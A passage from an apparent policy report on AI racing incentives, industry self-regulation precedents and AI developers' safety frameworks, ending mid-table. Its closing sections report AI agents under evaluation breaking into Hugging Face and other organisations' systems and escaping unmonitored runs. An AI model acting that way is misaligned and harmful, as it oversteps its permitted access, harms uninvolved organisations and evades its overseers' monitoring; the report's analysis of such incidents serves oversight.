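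A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's safe victory at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team dislikes losing as much as it dislikes a disaster. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

s = μ ÷ (n × e),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as teams join because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, which becomes less likely with every competitor. The speed it gains by cutting safety is as useful as before.

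The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the model when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information about skill makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to move faster, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind can take few safety precautions without risking its lead. With five teams that know nobody's skill, halving the hostility between them (e) reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Adding a team can also reduce the danger if teams know their own skill and hardly mind losing, because the best of many teams is likely to be more skilled.

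The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from small accidents. It therefore explains why racing is dangerous but cannot be used to estimate how dangerous the present race is. Its result on information is about developers knowing each other's skill, not each other's precautions. An inspector who could confirm that one developer was being careful would make it easier for its competitors to be careful too.

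### One company's disaster, everybody's reputation

A disaster can hurt companies that did not cause it. Trout describes how the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public and regulators against the whole American nuclear industry. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years. Suppose an AI disaster cost five developers $20 billion each in lost business. The developer that caused it would have had no reason to consider its competitors' $80 billion in losses when deciding how careful to be.

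The competitors do have a reason to watch one another, and nuclear operators eventually did so, as the next section describes. But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep each other's secrets. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other nuclear owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. Settlements like this protect the industry's sales by lowering q, the chance that a company is held accountable for harm.

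Even when all developers have good intentions, the most optimistic one can expose everyone to a dangerous system by releasing it. Suppose ten developers each examine a dangerous type of system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. With two developers, it would be about 10%. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, after a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues.

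### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push companies toward safety. Cirrus and Volvo won customers with safety, and in the models Trout reviews, companies that sell very similar products may spend too much on it as they try to take each other's customers. If the products are very different, each company has more power over its own buyers and tends to spend too little. AI developers work hard to stop chatbots from making things up because customers notice the errors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued more broadly in September 2026 that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

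Business customers may be more demanding than consumers. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk keeps many large companies from adopting AI. They express what a risky investment is worth to a buyer as

value = E − λσ,

where E is the expected return, σ measures how much the return varies and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose an AI system should earn a bank $10 million, with a σ of $4 million, and the bank's λ is 0.5. The system is worth $8 million to the bank. A more reliable one with the same expected return and a σ of $2 million is worth $9 million, so its developer can charge up to $1 million more. Audits, insurance and purchasing standards would help the bank tell the two apart.

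This is a good reason to expect reliable products, but σ covers only the bank's own returns. Moreira Tomei and his colleagues accept that such a calculation leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Zuckerberg's argument has the same limit, because a model that serves the bank well may also help a criminal attack a hospital.

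Competition for staff could do more for outsiders, since engineers may care about people who never buy the product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer he heads, tries to use this competition. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field.

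The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as to adopt better practices. He thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate. If he is right, the better practices would not make up for the added racing. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in. Amodei is an interested party, and his evidence is his own experience. It shows at most that hiring can spread a practice, not that the practice is adequate.

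Trout's review concludes that when the victims are outsiders, competition can lower safety if safety research is expensive and easy to copy, or if other investments pay better. On pollution, Stephen Farber and Robert Martin found in 1986 that companies in industries with fewer competitors invested more in pollution control, but Daniel Simon and Jeffrey Prince contradicted this in 2016. With so few studies, the more reliable guide is whether buyers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves.

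### What managers stand to lose

Managers make a company's decisions, and their interests differ from those of its owners. Suppose a manager who expects to stay four years can save $10 million a year by dropping a precaution. Without the precaution, there is a 1% chance of disaster each year. There is a 96% chance that no disaster happens before the manager leaves, and a bonus of 1% of profits would be $400,000 larger over the four years. Trout cites the sociologist John Downer, who argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Holding back part of the bonus for ten years would help, though many dangers take longer to appear.

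Paying managers in shares gives them a longer view, but it also gives them the view of shareholders, whose limited liability caps their losses. Suppose the $800 billion developer in Dean Ball's example could release a model early, with a 99% chance of earning an extra $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The shareholders expect to gain about $20 billion and lose $8 billion, so they favour the release. The expected harm is $50 billion. A manager who served these shareholders faithfully would release the model. (Investors who own shares in many companies might object, since the disaster would hurt their other holdings too.)

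People also misjudge rare events. According to the research Trout reviews, they may treat a very small chance as zero, or acknowledge the average risk but think their own is lower. A larger penalty has little effect on managers who are sure they will never pay it. Older companies in industries that have had disasters tend to manage the risk of rare events better. The AI industry is young, and the developer that builds the most powerful system fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger.

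### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. GM put it in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which cut the power to the steering and brakes and stopped the airbags from inflating. GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. Its board then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

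Valukas's 2014 report describes complaints about stalling from the time the Cobalt came out in 2004. GM's engineers treated the problem as an inconvenience for customers, because a driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They did not realise that the ignition switch also disabled the airbags. Because they classed the problem as an inconvenience, they weighed the cost of fixing it, whereas a safety defect would have required a recall. In 2005 they rejected a better switch that would have cost about 90 cents more per car, plus $400,000 for tooling, and saved 10 to 15 cents per car in warranty claims. GM told dealers to suggest that customers who complained take heavy items off their key rings.

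In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for later cars but kept the old part number, so colleagues investigating the crashes could not work out why newer cars had fewer problems. A Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbags in a 2007 crash report. GM had a copy, but nobody acted on it. In 2013 an expert hired by the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM took about ten more months to order the recall.

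Bad news did not easily reach GM's senior executives. Committees passed the problem to one another, and employees told Valukas about the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out. The company's lawyers settled cases over the crashes, but only the largest settlements needed the approval of its chief lawyer, who, according to the report, first heard of the defect in 2014. Valukas found no evidence that anyone had knowingly weighed lives against the cost of the switch.

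GM first acknowledged 13 deaths. The fund it set up to compensate victims eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

| What GM paid | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fine from the car safety regulator, 2014 | $35 million |
| Compensation fund | $595 million |
| Agreement with federal prosecutors, 2015 | $900 million |
| Settlements with other victims and with shareholders, 2015 | $575 million |
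| Settlement with the states, 2017 | $120 million |

These payments total about $2.2 billion, excluding the cost of the recall. At 90 cents each, better switches for all 2.6 million recalled cars would have cost under $3 million, including tooling. They were therefore worth buying even if the chance of having to make these payments was only about 1 in 800. Market penalties should have worked here, because the victims were mostly people in GM's own cars, the faulty part was identifiable, and GM could pay. L was large enough, but the people who rejected the better switch compared its cost with warranty claims rather than with L.

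GM dismissed 15 employees, including DeGiorgio, and disciplined five others. Prosecutors charged no individual. People who owned GM shares in 2005 paid nothing for the deaths, because the company's 2009 bankruptcy had wiped out their shares. Most of the penalties fell on the owners of the new company that took over GM's business.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

The two companies in the payoff table could both gain by promising each other to be careful. In the United States, such a promise may break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, including price fixing and agreements that do nothing but limit output, while for other forms of cooperation they weigh the benefits against the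 harm to competition. Courts could see a joint promise to slow AI development as a limit on output. Companies that share safety research but set their own timetables are in a much stronger legal position.

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence and left such exceptions to Congress.

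Cooperation between competitors can also make products worse. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to clean them more than the law required. Exempting AI companies from competition law could protect a similar agreement as easily as a useful one.

Whether AI developers should be allowed to coordinate on safety became a public dispute in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his request for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Within days, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission,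 a federal antitrust enforcer, responded. Speaking for himself, he said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations together, because the regulations could keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules.

Others thought an exemption was unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar views from Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, but that statement does not necessarily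 cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Official guidance on cooperation between competitors would help, but according to aicentral's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Developers can probably warn each other about a dangerous fault under existing law, but avoiding the outcome in the payoff table requires a promise to delay, which is much harder to defend. The scope of the request also became unclear. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for much more than a waiver for conversations. They wanted a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

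A law that set the same limits for every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary. Amodei proposed legislation of this kind in November 2026, including speed limits on the use of AI to build more capable AI. Such a law would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because the companies would no longer set the limits among themselves. They could still lobby for limits that favored them over smaller competitors.

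## The record of industries that policed themselves

Competitors have sometimes agreed on safety rules without waiting for a legislature, usually after a disaster at one company turned the public against all of them. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in response to the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. INPO has a very good reputation, while Responsible Care has a poor record on pollution, and the differences between them suggest when self-regulation can work.

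### What an industry code is supposed to do

Companies that fear a stricter law or a hostile public write a common code, check whether members follow it and punish those that don't. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox describe how a code might work without formal punishment. Chief executives may improve their plants to avoid embarrassment before their peers, staff may come to share the code's values, and weaker companies can copy the methods of stronger ones.

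The main attractions of self-regulation are still expertise, speed and low cost. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) says the chemical industry probably knew more than the government's workplace-safety agency about writing rules for chemical plants.

The main weakness of self-regulation is that membership is most valuable to the companies with the most to hide. Suppose a safety badge is worth $2 million a year to a clean chemical company and $4 million to a dirty one, because the dirty one has more critics to reassure. Following the code costs the clean company $1 million and the dirty one $6 million. The dirty company stays out if the association checks compliance. Otherwise it joins, ignores the code and gains $4 million, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once outsiders notice, the badge loses its value and the clean company has less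 reason to pay for it.

Expelling the dirty company would make the badge accurate, but the company still wouldn't clean up, because it would lose only $4 million by being expelled and would have to spend $6 million to clean up. It would clean up only if being outside the programme cost it more than $6 million, for instance because insurers required membership.

### Responsible Care and pollution

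The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, started Responsible Care in 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a campaign to use less office paper could count. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote their paper.

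King and Lenox tested the results with the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Member companies, which grew in number from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

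Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. In one model, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. Non-members may have improved faster because the programme drew critics' attention to them. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore more confident that membership had not made companies better than that it had made them worse.

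Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, the program would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise this objection in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They also question the output figures behind the earlier study, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80. To address the first problem, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not in itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

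An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership had no significant effect on toxic air pollution per employee, with likely effects ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In their final analysis of 3,278 plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The estimate changed considerably between the two versions, so the lack of any reduction is a safer conclusion than the size of the increase.

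Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller figure, 0.66 per 100 plants. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction for 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the benefit came early or that non-members caught up.

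Members had a selfish reason to follow the safety codes, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. This might explain why the programme did better on accidents than on pollution, but the accident results are too inconsistent to tell.

### What outside certification changed

In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but the reviewers did not audit the plants or look for broken regulations. Two years later a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, contacted members' plants and found that only 25% were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to provide.

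The industry then accepted the case for outside verification. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent body and renew it every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a government report that his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

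*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on their emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement. But the certifiers examined how a company managed its plants, and a company could presumably pass without reducing its emissions.

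### Inspection by other nuclear operators

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the classic account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, credits self-regulation with a surprising transformation of safety at American nuclear plants. The title refers to the reputation that all the operators share.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators, who know where problems are often missed. They give the plant a numerical grade and discuss their findings with its chief executive. The chief executives also meet every year and learn how one another's plants did, but the public does not see the grades. In a presentation, INPO's former head, James Ellis, attributes its success to the chief executives' involvement, the grades, confidentiality and pressure from the rest of the industry. He has an interest in INPO's reputation,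 but these features also distinguish it most clearly from early Responsible Care.

The grades also affect insurance rates. According to the blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of government inspectors, a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Operators also share the cost of a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act. A badly run plant therefore can't avoid the cost of complying by giving up its membership, as the dirty chemical company could.

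The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO. Rees calls it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Pressure from other operators was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner replaced its senior managers only after the closure.

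### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Output is an imperfect measure of safety, but a plant that rarely breaks down is usually a well-run one. It also earns more money, so owners had a reason to improve whether or not INPO asked them to.

Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms, operators gained experience, and from the late 1990s companies that specialised in running reactors bought many of the plants. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear and financial regulation, count INPO as one of several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. INPO probably contributed, since its inspectors worked on the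 kind of operating mistakes that had caused the accident, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing reprinted both a government audit urging the NRC to deal more aggressively with the issues behind the plant's shutdown and INPO's new principles for a strong safety culture. Having both INPO and the NRC inspect a plant provides less protection if they accept the same assurances from its owner.

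Unlike INPO, which works only on nuclear operations and leaves lobbying to others, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote the oil industry's safety standards and lobbied for the industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined the institute in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), after an offshore well blew out in 2010 and killed 11 people. Industry officials told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government had adopted many of the standards as regulations. For years the institute also resisted a rule that would have made every operator show it had a complete safety management system.

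From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The institute's conflict of interest is only one possible reason for the gap, but the companies evidently knew how to work more safely than they did in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Which conditions matter, and which hold for AI

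| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | At most 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every American operator, a few dozen at first | A handful of leaders, with rivals abroad |
| Shared fate | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and accident bill | Partly shared reputation |
| Inspection by peers | Reviews from 1996, but no audits | Regular inspections with grades | No regular inspections of one another |
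| Real sanctions | Threat of expulsion | Pressure from peers, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | No common penalty |
| Government able to step in | Pollution laws, but no power to enforce the code | A regulator that can close a plant | No federal licence to withdraw |

Nobody can say exactly how much each condition contributes, because there are only two main cases and they differ in so many ways. A shared reputation is clearly not enough, since the chemical industry had one. King and Lenox compare a shared reputation with a fishery. Fishermen who overfish destroy the stock they all live on, so they have to deal with the overfishing itself. Chemical companies mainly hurt one another through public opinion, which their association could try to improve without reducing pollution.

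AI developers are in a similar position. A disaster at one could bring strict laws on all of them, but until a disaster happens, they may see publicity as a cheaper defence than improving safety. Unlike nuclear operators, they do not share the cost of one another's accidents, and Friedman's scheme for shared liability is only a proposal.

An industry body with few members can more easily notice which ones are cutting corners. AI developers in the United States come close to being few enough, but a rival abroad need not join an American body. The lack of competition between nuclear operators may have mattered more than their number. When INPO began, most of them were regional monopolies and state regulators set their prices, so an operator could lend its best engineers to a neighbour without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods from one another. INPO's inspectors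 could also compare a plant with dozens of similar ones, while AI developers still disagree about which precautions are adequate.

The studies of Responsible Care suggest that inspection achieves little if it covers only procedures and failing carries no penalty. They also give reason to be wary of AI developers' pledges, covered in the next section, because the companies largely choose their own targets. An AI industry body could set common limits and hire independent inspectors, so that members would not have to reveal secrets to competitors. It would still need a way to punish members that failed. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its members. AI developers already face doubts about whether they may even agree on limits.

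In the nuclear case, the evidence is strongest for the importance of sanctions and a capable regulator, since an order to close Peach Bottom did more than years of criticism. William Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, drew a similar conclusion about oil, telling Claims Journal (2010) that any new industry body modelled on INPO would come on top of strong federal regulation. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. A developer that left an AI version of INPO today could keep its customers and go on releasing models.

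## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

No industry body inspects AI developers the way INPO inspects nuclear plants, so their self-regulation consists mostly of promises that each company writes for itself. The most detailed promises are safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Groups of companies also made shorter, looser promises to the White House in 2023 and again in September 2026.

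### From a dangerous capability to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual sequence. OpenAI tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical, and tests new models against them. If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI adds safeguards and then decides whether to release it. The table shows these steps for cyberattacks.

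| Step | OpenAI's rule | What OpenAI judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capability | Track it if it could plausibly cause severe, measurable and new harm that is immediate or irreversible | Which capabilities qualify |
| Set the thresholds | High: automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: working attacks through unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without human help | Where the lines lie |
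| Test | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then deeper studies if needed | Whether the results amount to High or Critical |
| Apply safeguards | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Decide on release | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Whether to follow it |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who can change the safety rules work for the company or sit on its board. OpenAI's executives make the final decision under its rules, and a board committee oversees them. Outside experts can test a model or its safeguards, but only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and the board approves changes to the policy.

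A framework still has some use because staff can point to a written rule when a colleague wants to skip a test, and outsiders can compare what the company did with what it promised. But a threshold such as "many well-protected systems" is vague, and a company that would bear only part of the harm from a disaster has a reason to interpret it leniently.

The first step also leaves out most diffuse harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit its criteria, and it now handles political manipulation through other policies. A model that slowly made millions of people worse informed would therefore not cross any threshold in the framework.

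### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

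In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on each item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

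The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, and Apple last with 13%, or four items.

| Commitment or item | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark or identify AI-made sound and images | Average score of 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | Average score of 34%, and eight companies at zero |
| Protect model weights | Average score of 17%, and eleven companies at zero |
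| Share risk information with the government | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Help citizens understand AI | No company |

The highest average is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%. The full marks for reporting capabilities are easy to explain, because describing what a model can do also advertises it.

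Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for protecting them is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only the lower figure is consistent with the companies' individual scores. A company that scores zero may still protect its weights, because it has commercial reasons to do so and describing its protections in public might help a thief. The low score for rewarding outsiders who find faults is stronger evidence of neglect, because such a programme works only if people know about it.

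Some scores may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what they committed to.

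### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

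Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

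Politicians had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and no single company could implement some of the planned safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and that companies will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

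Its main argument is the one from the payoff table in the section on competition, plus the point that a developer that pauses alone can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable account of what a lone pause would achieve, but every developer, including the least careful, can use the same argument.

The policy worked while Anthropic could afford to comply with it. To comply, Anthropic developed better filters to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and it began using them in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic later withdrew the pledge, before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have required a halt to development.

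Two narrower promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The old pledge would have covered a close race in which one competitor is careless, but neither of these promises does.

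In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Independent experts must review a risk report only if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company and lets the reviewers publish their criticism. It also publishes its changes to the policy, and it had made three more by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

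Critics thought the loss of the pledge mattered more than the new reports. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded AI developers' safety promises are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not to let safety interfere much with its business plans. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

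Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so nobody should have mistaken it for a contract. But the critics are right that others cannot rely on it much. A pledge to pause is useful to the public mainly when pausing is expensive, and a company whose board can vote to withdraw the pledge can do so at that point.

OpenAI has a comparable clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. As written, this is firmer than Anthropic's new policy, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can show that a competitor lacks them. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions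 are met.

### When testing did the damage

In July 2026, an incident tested these frameworks in a way that AI developers had not planned for. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI investigated and said the following week that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, and OpenAI had made all of them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

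Under its framework, OpenAI tested versions of a model that rarely refused requests, because a determined criminal might find a way around the refusals. These versions were more dangerous than the one customers received. The framework required some security measures during development, but the strictest safeguards for a model at the High level were added after the test and before release, so they could not prevent harm during the test.

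OpenAI also did not monitor its models closely enough. It mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and missed some runs in which models could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

Anthropic then found that its models had done something similar, which it announced after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes break-ins at three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The count had risen to four by the end of September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), which also mentions an incident at Meta.

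The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test, and some were more likely than others to learn who was responsible. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed an intruder and went public, which left OpenAI with little choice but to investigate. The public learned of Anthropic's cases because Anthropic disclosed them, which counts in favour of self-regulation. But Anthropic did so when the whole industry was under scrutiny, and nobody outside a company can count the incidents it has not disclosed.

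### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the break-in, the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

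Some later pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets a higher score when it succeeds. Another affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Act of restraint | What prompted it | Cost | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
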